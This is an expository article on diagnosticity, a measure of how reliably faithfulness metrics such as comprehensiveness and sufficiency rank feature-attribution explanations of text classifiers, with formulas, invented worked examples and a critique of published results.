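# Diagnosticity as a criterion for judging feature-attribution explanations

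## Attributions, rationales and the scores used to judge them

A feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. The many attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so researchers grade attributions with formulas called faithfulness metrics, which estimate how accurately an attribution reflects what the model relied on. The metrics' results also conflict. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed grading the metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations of the same prediction as better. The paper's experiments used text classifiers, and most of the vocabulary below comes from work on those.

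### From a text to a rationale

A text classifier sorts a text into one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) describes a typical design, in which the model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. An encoder then transforms these vectors, usually adding to each some information about the surrounding tokens. The model combines them in a weighted sum to get one vector for the whole text. A final layer converts this vector into one number per class, and the softmax function rescales those numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability on the full text.

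A sentiment classifier might score a review 0.95 positive and 0.05 negative without showing which words were responsible. An attribution method gives each token a score for its contribution to that output.

Seven methods recur in this literature. Two of them alter the text and record how the output changes. Word omission removes one token at a time and scores it by how much the predicted class's probability falls. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that linear model's coefficients as the scores.

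Another four methods use the model's internals. Three of them use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. A saliency map scores a token by the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding. Input times gradient multiplies that gradient by the embedding. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, often all zeros, to the real one. The fourth, DeepLift, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. An embedding has many dimensions, so its gradient is a vector and has to be reduced to a single score. Chan and colleagues did this in two ways for saliency and integrated gradients, taking either the mean over the dimensions or the vector's length, and treated the results as separate methods. The choice matters because only the mean can be negative, which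 indicates evidence against the class.

The seventh method, attention, uses the weights from the model's own weighted sum as its scores. These weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like a ready-made explanation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest weight to zero in trained classifiers, and the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. Erasing more items in order of attention often changed the decision sooner than erasing them in random order, but ordering by gradients often changed it sooner still.

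Many tests use a rationale rather than the scores themselves. A rationale is the subset of tokens offered as the explanation, usually the k tokens with the highest scores. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked supporting passages, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) set k for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. Converting scores to a rationale loses information about the size of the scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023) point out in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that two attributions with the same top tokens yield the same rationale, even if they weight those tokens differently.

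### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects what the model relied on to make a prediction. It is plausible to the extent that it agrees with human judgement, regardless of what the model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticised researchers for repeatedly conflating the two and asked them to state which one they were measuring.

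*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, gives two extreme cases that distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of every weight in the model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody because nobody could follow it. Suppose instead that we ask people which words would matter to them if they were classifying the review, and present their answer as the explanation of the model. That explanation is as plausible as an explanation can be, but it has nothing to do with the model.

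Attributions fall between these extremes, which makes them harder to judge by eye. Suppose an attribution for a sentiment classifier gives its highest scores to "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The attribution may be wrong, or, as Lyu and colleagues note, it may be accurate because the classifier really does use those words, owing to an accidental pattern in its training data. A reader who rejects the attribution because it looks odd has tested only its plausibility. Trusting an inaccurate attribution because it looks reasonable is probably worse. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and co-workers, who trained a model to put minimal attention on "he" and "she" while it still relied on gender for its predictions. A user who read the attention weights would have found no sign of the bias.

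For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because if people already knew what the model was doing, they would not need the explanation. They also exclude the correct labels of the examples, since an explanation method should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. This leaves no reference answer to compare an explanation with, but a researcher can still change the input and run the model again.

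### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests remove or keep whole tokens. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted class on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale and $p(r)$ is the probability when the model gets the rationale alone. Both formulas track the class that the model predicted on the full input, even if the shortened text would now fall into another class.

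Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing tokens that the model relied on should lower the probability of its prediction. Sufficiency in this raw form should be low, because a good rationale on its own keeps that probability close to its original value. Confusingly, a more sufficient rationale therefore gets a lower score. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the supposedly important tokens, which counts against the attribution. Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident in its answer from the rationale alone than from the whole text.

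Both numbers depend on the length of the rationale, so the usual practice is to compute them for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average. For comprehensiveness, in the version that Chan and colleagues use,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{q \in \{1,5,10,20,50\}} \big[\,p(x) - p(x \setminus r_{q\%})\,\big]$$

and sufficiency has $p(r_{q\%})$ in place of $p(x \setminus r_{q\%})$. The original formula in *ERASER* also counts an empty rationale and divides by six. Published values from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The order of two attributions on the same input comes out the same either way, because the extra term is zero for comprehensiveness and identical for both attributions in the case of sufficiency. Short texts add a small practical nuisance: 1% of a 20-token sentence is a fifth of a token, and the software has to round it to something.

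On film reviews averaging 774 tokens, DeYoung and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. The sufficiencies were 0.093, 0.097 and 0.330. LIME does best on both measures, and random scores do clearly worse, though their comprehensiveness is above zero. Yet on the same reviews, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of overlap where higher is better). Attention was therefore more plausible than LIME but less faithful, if these two metrics are reliable. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention was almost no better than random scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122 for both.

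Raw differences also depend on the model's habits. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the case of a classifier that looks for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" even when the input is empty. For a "no attack" prediction, an empty rationale then has nearly perfect sufficiency, though it explains nothing. Their remedy is to measure everything against the drop from the full input to an empty one:

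$$d_0 = \max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(\varnothing)\big)$$

They set any negative difference to zero, and they turn sufficiency around so that higher is better. After some simplification their normalised versions are

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x \setminus r)\big)}{d_0}$$

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(r)\big)}{d_0}$$

with both results clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Higher is now better for both. Zhao and Aletras use these versions, again averaged over the five lengths. The clipping means that quite different rationales can receive exactly the same score, typically 0 or 1. There is also a gap in the definition: if the model is at least as confident on the empty input as on the full one, $d_0$ is zero and neither fraction exists, so whoever writes the software has to settle on a convention.

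### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a film review has 20 tokens, three of which are sentiment words, and a two-class classifier gives it a positive-class probability of 0.95. One attribution ranks the three sentiment words highest, so they form its rationale for k = 3. A random attribution, whose scores do not depend on the model, ranks three other tokens highest. This is a common result, since three tokens drawn at random from 20 miss all the sentiment words about 60% of the time. The example covers only one rationale length, with no averaging.

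| Rationale | Probability after removing it | Probability when keeping only it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution's top three | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
| Random three | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 |

The attribution does much better than the random rationale on both metrics. The normalised versions also depend on the classifier's output for an empty input. Suppose it gives the positive class a probability of 0.50, so that $d_0$ is 0.45. The attribution's normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which clipping reduces to 1, and its normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.45, or about 0.89. The random rationale scores about 0.04 and 0.11. The attribution still ranks first, but its comprehensiveness is now at the maximum. If removing another attribution's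 rationale left a probability of 0.30, that attribution would also score 1, even though its raw comprehensiveness would be higher.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree when a text contains repeated evidence, because a passage can then be enough for a prediction without being necessary to it. Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia comment that contains two personal attacks, of which the human annotator marked only one. The marked words alone were enough for the model's prediction, with a sufficiency of 1.0 on their scale, where 1 is best. Comprehensiveness was 0.001, because the other attack remained after the marked words were removed.

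### Flips and correlations

Chan and colleagues compare these two metrics and four others. Two of the four depend only on whether the predicted class changes, which researchers call a decision flip, and not on probabilities.

The simpler metric removes the highest-scored token and gives 1 if the prediction flips and 0 if it does not, so higher is better. Chrysostomou and Aletras report it as the percentage of flips over a test set. Citing those results, Chan and colleagues put the rate at 14% or less for recent attribution methods. The rate is low because removing one token seldom changes the input enough to flip the prediction.

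The other decision-flip metric, fraction of tokens, removes tokens from the highest-ranked down and records the fraction removed when the prediction first flips. A lower score is better. In the invented review, the prediction has flipped by the time the three sentiment words are removed (0.40 positive means 0.60 negative), so the attribution scores at most 3/20 = 0.15. The idea goes back to Serrano and Smith, who erased the model's internal representations at the attention layer. Later work, including that of Chrysostomou and Aletras, removes the tokens themselves. If the prediction never flips, Chan and colleagues assign the worst score, 1, whereas Serrano and Smith left such cases out. A flip is also less likely, whatever the order of removal, when the model predicts the same class for an empty input as for the full text.

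The remaining two metrics take in the whole list of scores. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, included versions of both in a software toolkit for explanations, though neither metric was new. For the correlation metric, one removes each token in turn, notes the predicted class's probability each time, and computes

$$-\rho(u, p)$$

where $u$ is the list of scores, $p$ the matching list of probabilities and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation. Removing a high-scored token should leave a low probability behind, so a faithful attribution gives a negative correlation, and the minus sign makes higher better.

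Monotonicity starts from an empty input and adds tokens from the lowest-scored to the highest. The toolkit's version checks whether the probability rises as positive evidence is added. Chan and colleagues instead take the Pearson correlation between each token's score and the probability just after adding it. A higher correlation is better.

Both metrics remain in use, but their formulas sometimes vary, so two papers that report a "faithfulness correlation" may have computed different things. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), for instance, replaces random groups of features with a baseline value and correlates each group's summed scores with the change in output.

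### One sentence, two verdicts

All six metrics are meant to measure the same property, but removal-based metrics conflict with one another. In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2022) added two criteria that do not rely on removing tokens, and found that conclusions about how faithful an explanation is can vary substantially with the notion of faithfulness used.

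Chan and colleagues open with the example of a single line from a film review: "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They trained a convolutional network, a fairly small neural classifier, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of such lines, and used four methods to explain its output on this one. Word omission ranked first on sufficiency, followed by integrated gradients, the saliency map and LIME. On fraction of tokens, LIME and word omission swapped places.

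Both rankings are calculated correctly, but the metrics reward different properties. Sufficiency rewards an attribution whose top tokens are enough on their own to support the prediction, while fraction of tokens rewards one for which removing only a few top tokens changes the prediction. The comment with two insults shows how much these properties can differ, and researchers disagree about which of them a good explanation should have. Someone choosing among the four methods for this sentence would keep LIME under one metric and drop it first under the other. This conflict led Chan and colleagues to look for a way to judge the metrics themselves.

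## What diagnosticity measures and how it is computed

Chan and colleagues judge a metric by how often it gets a comparison right. Take two attributions, $u$ and $v$, for the same prediction of the same model. Write $u \succ v$ if $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if the faithfulness metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. The diagnosticity of $F$ is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

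Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric $F$ scores $u$ as better, among those in which $u$ is the more faithful attribution. A better score is higher for comprehensiveness and lower for raw sufficiency. A metric that always scores the more faithful attribution as better has a diagnosticity of 1, and one that ranks each pair at random has 0.5.

Diagnosticity depends only on which of the two scores is better, not on the size of the gap, so it can be used to compare metrics with different units, such as a difference in probability and a fraction of tokens. A tie counts as a failure.

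A metric's diagnosticity, $D(F)$, is a probability over a population of pairs, so it can vary with the texts, the classifier and the kinds of attribution in those pairs. The definition does not specify these, and whoever estimates $D(F)$ has to choose them.

### Pairs that nobody can certify

The obvious way to estimate $D(F)$ is to collect pairs in which the more faithful attribution is known and count how often $F$ picks it. But nobody has such pairs. Anyone with a dependable way of telling which of two attributions is more faithful would already have the metric that everybody is looking for. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox and settle for pairs in which $u$ is very likely to be more faithful. They define the relaxed version, ε-diagnosticity, as

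$$D_\varepsilon(F) = P\big(u \succ_F v \mid P(u \succ v) > 1 - \varepsilon\big)$$

where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the doubt about each pair. With ε = 0.05, $u$ is more faithful than $v$ with a probability above 95%.

Of two particular attributions, one either is more faithful or is not, so the inner probability is naturally read as describing the procedure that produced the pair. If a procedure puts the more faithful attribution first 97 times in 100, each pair from it has an inner probability of 0.97.

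A golden set $Z_\varepsilon$ is a collection of pairs that meets two conditions. The pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and in every pair $P(u \succ v)$ exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$. Given such a set, the estimate is just a proportion:

$$D_\varepsilon(F) \approx \frac{\text{number of golden-set pairs in which } F \text{ prefers } u}{\text{number of golden-set pairs}}$$

By the law of large numbers, this proportion approaches $D_\varepsilon(F)$ as the set grows.

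### The sampling procedure

Chan and colleagues build each pair in the golden set from a real attribution and a random one. An attribution method derives its scores from the model's outputs or gradients, whereas random scores don't depend on the model, so the real attribution should nearly always be more faithful. Other researchers dispute whether random scores are a fair stand-in for unfaithful explanations. The procedure for one dataset and one trained classifier is as follows.

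1. Draw a text at random from the test set, together with the classifier's prediction for it.
2. Draw one of six attribution methods at random: LIME, word omission, the saliency map in its mean and vector-length versions, and integrated gradients in the same two versions.
3. Run that method on the text. Its scores are $u$.
4. For each token, draw a number from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. These numbers are $v$.
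5. Add $(u, v)$ to the golden set and start again, until the set holds $K$ pairs.
6. Compute the metric $F$ for both members of every pair, record 1 if it prefers $u$ and 0 if it does not, and take the average.

The first five steps do not involve $F$, so all the metrics can be compared on the same golden set. Chan and colleagues used $K$ = 8,000 for each combination of dataset and classifier.

For most metrics, the uniform distribution in step 4 could be replaced by any other continuous distribution. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two decision-flip metrics depend only on the order of the tokens, so the draw just shuffles them. The correlation metric and monotonicity also use the size of the scores, so the choice of distribution could affect their results.

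In their own experiments, Zhao and Aletras ran every attribution method on every data point instead of randomly drawing texts and methods in the first two steps. The choice of texts and methods therefore adds no randomness, though the random scores still vary.

### Five invented pairs

Suppose the first draw is the line "a dull and endless film", which a classifier labels negative with probability 0.90, and the method drawn is the mean version of integrated gradients. All figures in this example are invented.

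| Token | a | dull | and | endless | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients ($u$) | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Uniform draw ($v$) | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

To keep the arithmetic short, the rationale here is the single highest-scored token, which is "dull" for $u$ and "and" for $v$. Removing "dull" lowers the probability of the negative class to 0.62, so $u$ has a comprehensiveness of 0.28. Removing "and" lowers it only to 0.89, so $v$ has a comprehensiveness of 0.01. Because $u$ does better on comprehensiveness, this pair contributes a 1. It also does better on sufficiency, because "dull" alone gives a probability of 0.85 and "and" alone gives 0.52.

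Four more draws complete the set.

| Pair | Method drawn | Comprehensiveness of $u$ and $v$ | Prefers $u$? | Sufficiency of $u$ and $v$ (lower is better) | Prefers $u$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated gradients, mean | 0.28, 0.01 | 1 | 0.05, 0.38 | 1 |
| 2 | LIME | 0.41, 0.12 | 1 | 0.10, 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | Word omission | 0.33, 0.05 | 1 | 0.30, 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | Saliency map, length | 0.07, 0.15 | 0 | 0.25, 0.08 | 0 |
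| 5 | LIME | 0.52, 0.20 | 1 | 0.04, 0.31 | 1 |

The estimate is 4/5 = 0.8 for comprehensiveness and 3/5 = 0.6 for sufficiency. The difference comes from one pair out of five, so it is not meaningful. With 8,000 independent pairs, chance moves an estimate by about one percentage point either way. That figure is slightly too low for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose test set has only 1,821 lines, so each line appears more than four times on average. The draws are independent samples from that test set, but they carry less information about film reviews in general than 8,000 different lines would.

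In pair 4, both metrics preferred the random scores. They may have been wrong. Or the saliency map may have done badly on this text, while the random scores happened to highlight a word that the classifier relied on. In that case, the metrics were right and the worse explanation was labelled as the better one. Either way, the result counts as a failure for both metrics.

### Why the relaxed value is close to the true one

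Chan and colleagues prove that pairs of this kind can shift the result by no more than ε. Suppose that every pair in the golden set has a probability of exactly $1 - \varepsilon$ of being the right way round. When it is, $F$ prefers $u$ with probability $D(F)$. When it isn't, $F$ still prefers $u$ with some other probability; call it $W$. Adding up the two cases gives

$$D_\varepsilon(F) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,D(F) + \varepsilon W = D(F) + \varepsilon\,\big(W - D(F)\big)$$

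$W$ and $D(F)$ are both probabilities, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and therefore

$$|D_\varepsilon(F) - D(F)| \le \varepsilon$$

For example, a metric with $D(F)$ = 0.80 and $W$ = 0.20 has a relaxed value of 0.74 when ε is 0.10.

The theorem this is meant to prove is worded slightly differently. It covers pairs whose probability is greater than $1 - \varepsilon$ and claims an error strictly below $\varepsilon$. The same calculation also proves this version. If a pair has probability $1 - \delta$, with $\delta < \varepsilon$, its error is at most $\delta$, so the average error over such pairs is below $\varepsilon$.

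The formula can score a perfect metric below a cruder one, because reversed pairs lower a metric's relaxed value only when it judges them correctly. A perfect metric never prefers the less faithful attribution, so it has $D(F) = 1$ and $W = 0$, and its relaxed value is $1 - \varepsilon$. A metric that prefers every real attribution to every random one, even when the random one is more faithful, has a relaxed value of 1.

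Solving the equation for $D(F)$ shows that, if the relaxed value is $m$, $D(F)$ lies between $(m - \varepsilon)/(1 - \varepsilon)$ and $m/(1 - \varepsilon)$. For $m$ = 0.75 and ε = 0.05, the range is 0.74 to 0.79, which is good enough for most purposes. For ε = 0.20, the range is 0.69 to 0.94, and two metrics a few points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

### What the proof takes for granted

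Much therefore depends on ε, which Chan and colleagues did not measure. They call it "presumably small" based on the argument about where the scores come from. That argument makes it plausible that real attributions usually beat random ones, but it doesn't establish the size of ε, which may well differ between attribution methods and between datasets. A larger sample doesn't help either, because more pairs reduce the sampling error but don't change ε.

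Measuring ε requires pairs with a known answer, and obtaining those was the original difficulty. One way to get them is to use a model simple enough to read. Chan and colleagues suggest linear regression, where a faithful attribution can be derived from the model itself, but leave this to future work. *AttributionLab* (2023) applies a similar idea to images. It tests attribution methods in a designed environment where the relevant features are known, and compares positive scores with the features that count in favour and negative scores with those that count against. In such a setting, one could count how often a method does worse than random scores. This would give an ε for the designed environment, and applying it to an ordinary trained classifier would require another assumption.

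A golden set can also be built without random scores. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) needed pairs of explanations written in ordinary sentences, for which random text would not be a sensible comparison. They therefore edited what a language model treats as fact. If one copy of the model is edited so that Berlin is the capital of France and another so that London is, both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that fits one copy is therefore unfaithful to the other, and the metric scores both explanations against the same copy. Zaman and Srivastava omit ε from their formula, though some doubt remains because an edit may not fully work. All the metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline on these pairs.

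The proof also assumes that $F$ has the same success rate on correctly ordered golden-set pairs as on all pairs in which $u$ is more faithful, which is $D(F)$. The proof does not justify this assumption, which probably matters more in practice than the previous one. Suppose that a metric is right in 95% of comparisons between a real and a random attribution, but in only 60% of comparisons between two real ones. The golden set would give it a diagnosticity of 0.95, even with ε at zero, but the relevant figure for someone choosing between LIME and integrated gradients is 0.60.

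The attribution methods in the golden set can also favour a particular metric. Word omission and the correlation metric use the same single-token removals, so word omission gets a perfect correlation by construction, unless every removal has the same effect. Random scores almost never match that correlation, except on very short texts. Word omission supplies about one pair in six, so if the correlation metric ranked only half of the other pairs correctly, its diagnosticity would still be about 0.58 (1/6 + 5/12).

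Finally, the definition assumes that one of the two attributions is more faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) trace conflicts such as the one between sufficiency and comprehensiveness to the general idea of faithfulness, which doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model. They argue that the explanation's use has to justify the choice of metric. On this view, showing that a metric measures something reliably does not show that it measures the right thing. For the comment with two insults, it may be impossible to say which of two rationales is more faithful without first deciding whether a rationale should be sufficient or necessary for the prediction. Random scores should be less faithful by either standard, so the golden set mostly avoids this problem, but only by using easier pairs.

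### Testing the metric, then using it

A faithfulness score describes an explanation, while diagnosticity describes the metric that produced the score, much as an error rate describes a medical test and not a patient. An attribution can therefore score badly on a highly diagnostic metric, and a bad attribution can score well on a metric with low diagnosticity.

Diagnosticity indicates how far a user can trust a metric's preference for one attribution over another. Suppose a metric has a diagnosticity of 0.75 on pairs of the relevant kind, never produces ties, and is comparing two attributions that seemed equally good beforehand. Its preference is then wrong one time in four. Chan and colleagues name two main uses for faithfulness metrics. This error rate is high for spotting individual unfaithful explanations, but it may be tolerable for comparing attribution methods by their average scores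 over a dataset, because unrelated errors tend to cancel over many texts. Averaging over more texts does not remove errors that all favour the same method.

Researchers are meant to test the metrics first and then compare attribution methods using a metric that passed. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and they want diagnosticity considered before speed because a fast metric is useless if it cannot distinguish good attributions from bad ones. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency require at most five runs of the model per attribution, while the correlation metric and monotonicity require one run per token, an average of 193 runs for the longer film reviews in their experiments.

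The choice of metric can change the result of a faithfulness comparison, as Zhao and Aletras (2024) show in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*. They ran five attribution methods on classifiers built from monolingual and multilingual models in five languages. Besides the ordinary metrics, they used "soft" versions that earlier work had found more robust. These mask random parts of each token's embedding, in proportion to its score, instead of removing whole tokens. Zhao and Aletras divided every score by the score of random attributions, so a value above 1 means better than random. On French tasks, comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for a French model and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, while soft comprehensiveness gave 1.095 and 1.099. Researchers therefore need to decide which metric to trust before asking whether attributions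 are less faithful for the multilingual model.

That study also uses random attributions, but as the zero point for grading explanations. In a golden set, random attributions help grade the metric, which should rate them as worse than the attributions they are paired with.

### When the metric's score becomes the method's

The two jobs are easy to confuse when a paper reports diagnosticity separately for each attribution method, as Zhao and Aletras did in 2023 when they introduced the soft metrics. They describe diagnosticity as the probability that $u$ is the more faithful explanation, given the metric. The original definition is the probability that the metric prefers $u$, given that $u$ is more faithful. Their formula is the same average as before, but their wording makes it sound like a statement about $u$.

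They then break the average down by attribution method. Soft comprehensiveness scored DeepLift's attributions above random ones in 56.1% of pairs, against 51.4 to 52.6% for the other four methods, and they call DeepLift the most faithful method by that metric. DeepLift's figure was the second-lowest of the five on ordinary normalised comprehensiveness, at 37.2%, and the lowest on both versions of sufficiency. If these percentages measured how good the methods are, the metrics would again give conflicting rankings, which is the problem diagnosticity was supposed to help with.

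If the metric is sound and held fixed, the rate at which a method beats random scores is a rough measure of the method's faithfulness. But the same percentage cannot also be evidence that the metric is sound. A low figure for DeepLift could mean that its attributions are often no better than random, or that they are good but the metric often fails to score them above random ones.

The equation from the proof separates the two explanations. For example, a metric with $D(F)$ = 0.8 and $W$ = 0.2 might be tested on two invented attribution methods, one that loses to random scores in 2% of pairs and another that loses in 30%. The metric's relaxed diagnosticity is then 0.79 on the first method's pairs and 0.62 on the second's, although the metric is equally good in both cases. Conversely, two equally faithful methods will get different figures if the metric handles one kind of attribution better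 than the other. We cannot tell from the percentages alone which has happened, because each depends on both the metric and the method.

This dependence remains after averaging over six methods, as Chan and colleagues do, because a different list of methods could give the same metric a different diagnosticity. Comparisons between metrics are safest when every metric is tested on the same golden set.

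## How to read a diagnosticity score

Chan and colleagues published the first diagnosticity scores in 2022, testing all six metrics on the same golden sets. They used two kinds of classifier. One was a network with a single convolutional layer, which processes three neighbouring tokens at a time. The other was BERT, a much larger pretrained language model in which each token's representation depends on all the others in the text. They trained each kind to judge the sentiment of single lines from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, to judge the sentiment of whole film reviews from IMDB, and to sort AG News articles by topic. Two classifiers and three tasks make six settings, each with its own 8,000 pairs.

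The table gives the averages over the three datasets. The last column is the average number of times the model has to run to score one attribution.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.69% | 75.53% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.60% | 75.14% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.34% | 74.87% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.91% | 70.97% | 87.1 |
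| Fraction of tokens | 67.62% | 64.04% | 39.4 |
| Flip after removing the top token | 8.07% | 10.47% | 1.0 |

Comprehensiveness has the highest average for both classifiers. With BERT, it scored the real attribution higher in slightly more than three out of four pairs, which is about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

The rankings behind these averages vary by classifier and dataset. Monotonicity came first in three of the six settings (both classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the convolutional network on IMDB) and comprehensiveness in the other three. With BERT, comprehensiveness beat sufficiency on every dataset. Chan and colleagues suggest that this is because removing important tokens changes the context of all the remaining ones. They did not test this, and the explanation seems incomplete to me, since keeping only the rationale also changes the context, usually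 by more. With the convolutional network, sufficiency beat comprehensiveness on both film-review datasets.

The metrics differ far more in the computation they require than in their diagnosticity scores. Fraction of tokens stops as soon as the prediction flips, so the number of model runs depends on the text. It takes 9.3 runs for a line from the Treebank and 78.7 for an IMDB review. Scoring both members of 8,000 IMDB pairs takes 80,000 runs with comprehensiveness and about 3.1 million with monotonicity, which needs one run per token.

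Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency based on these figures. Both metrics have higher diagnosticity than fraction of tokens and need less computation, and they match monotonicity's diagnosticity with a small part of its computation. Chan and colleagues reject the single-token flip, which needs the least computation of all, because a diagnosticity below 0.1 is "below an acceptable level", though they don't say where the acceptable level begins. The case against monotonicity is almost entirely about computation, so someone with a few hundred short sentences to check has little reason to rule it out.

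### How large a gap has to be

The paper gives no margins of error, but the number of pairs is enough to work out rough ones. For a diagnosticity $D$ estimated from $K$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{K}}$$

With $D$ = 0.75 and $K$ = 8,000, the standard error is 0.0048. Doubling it gives the usual 95% margin, about one percentage point for a single setting. For an average over three datasets, the margin is a little over half a point.

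Comparing two metrics requires the margin of error for the difference between their scores. Chan and colleagues tested the metrics on the same pairs, so this margin depends on how often both metrics failed on the same pair, which the paper does not report. For two averages in the table, the margin is about 0.8 points if the metrics' failures were unrelated. It is smaller if they mostly failed on the same pairs, and not much above 0.9 even if they never did.

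With BERT, comprehensiveness leads sufficiency by 3.1 points and monotonicity by 3.4, well outside any of these margins. Sufficiency ranks second, but it leads monotonicity by only 0.26 points with BERT and 0.27 with the convolutional network, and chance could easily produce either lead. With the convolutional network, the top three metrics are within 0.66 points of each other, so even first place is doubtful. Chan and colleagues also write that the two flip metrics have the two lowest averages. That is true with the convolutional network, but with BERT the correlation metric scored 0.71 points below the fraction-of-tokens flip metric, too small a gap to rank the two.

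These margins are too small for the Treebank if the scores are meant to apply to new lines of the same kind, because its golden sets reuse the same 1,821 test lines. The margin would stay at one point if a metric's success didn't depend on the line, but would grow to about 2.2 points if the line alone determined the result, because each repeat would then add no information. The actual margin is somewhere between, since each repeat brings new random scores and often a different attribution method. With BERT on the Treebank, comprehensiveness's lead of 4.35 points over sufficiency would hold even with the 2.2-point margin. The problem is milder for AG News, which has 7,600 test articles, and slight for IMDB, which has 25,000.

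Scores can also vary because the classifier can turn out differently each time it is trained. Zhao and Aletras trained each model with five random seeds and averaged the results. Chan and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, so their table doesn't show how much retraining would change that figure.

### Ties and the chance level

The original definition of diagnosticity counts ties as failures, so a metric can score below the 50% expected from a coin flip without ranking random scores higher more often than not. The 8.07% for the single-token flip therefore doesn't mean that this metric ranks random scores higher nine times out of ten.

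Call the share of pairs in which the metric prefers the real attribution $s$, the share in which it prefers the random one $l$, and the share of ties $t$. The three add up to 1, and the diagnosticity under the strict rule is just $s$. A metric that cannot tell the two explanations apart prefers each of them equally often, so $s = l$ and

$$s = \frac{1-t}{2}$$

Chance is therefore 50% only for a metric that never ties. For one that ties in 84% of pairs it is 8%.

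The single-token flip metric will often produce ties, because it gives two attributions different scores only when exactly one of their top tokens causes a flip. This happens so rarely that Chan and colleagues put the share of explanations the metric cannot distinguish at up to 86%. The metric scores the real attribution higher only when that attribution's top token causes a flip, so its strict diagnosticity cannot exceed the rate of such flips.

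Zaman and Srivastava changed the rule in 2025. A win still counts 1 and a loss 0, but a tie now counts one half:

$$\text{half-credit score} = s + \frac{t}{2}$$

The new rule is meant to ensure that a metric assigning random scores has an expected diagnosticity of 0.5, and it does so whatever the share of ties. It also matches a user's situation, since someone who has to choose between two explanations with equal scores can only guess at random and will be right half the time.

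Chan and colleagues do not report how the other 91.93% of pairs split between losses and ties. The table shows what the 8.07% would mean for several invented shares of losses.

| Losses | Ties | Wins among pairs without a tie | Half-credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.93% | 100% | 54.0% |
| 2% | 89.93% | 80% | 53.0% |
| 8.07% | 83.86% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 71.93% | 29% | 44.0% |

The same published score could come from a metric that is always right when it has a preference or from one that is mostly wrong. With half credit for ties, the single-token flip scores at most 54.0% with BERT. Every other metric scores at least 66.9% under the strict rule, and half credit can only raise those scores. Chan and colleagues were therefore right to rank the single-token flip last, but its 8.07% doesn't justify the claim that it favours random scores.

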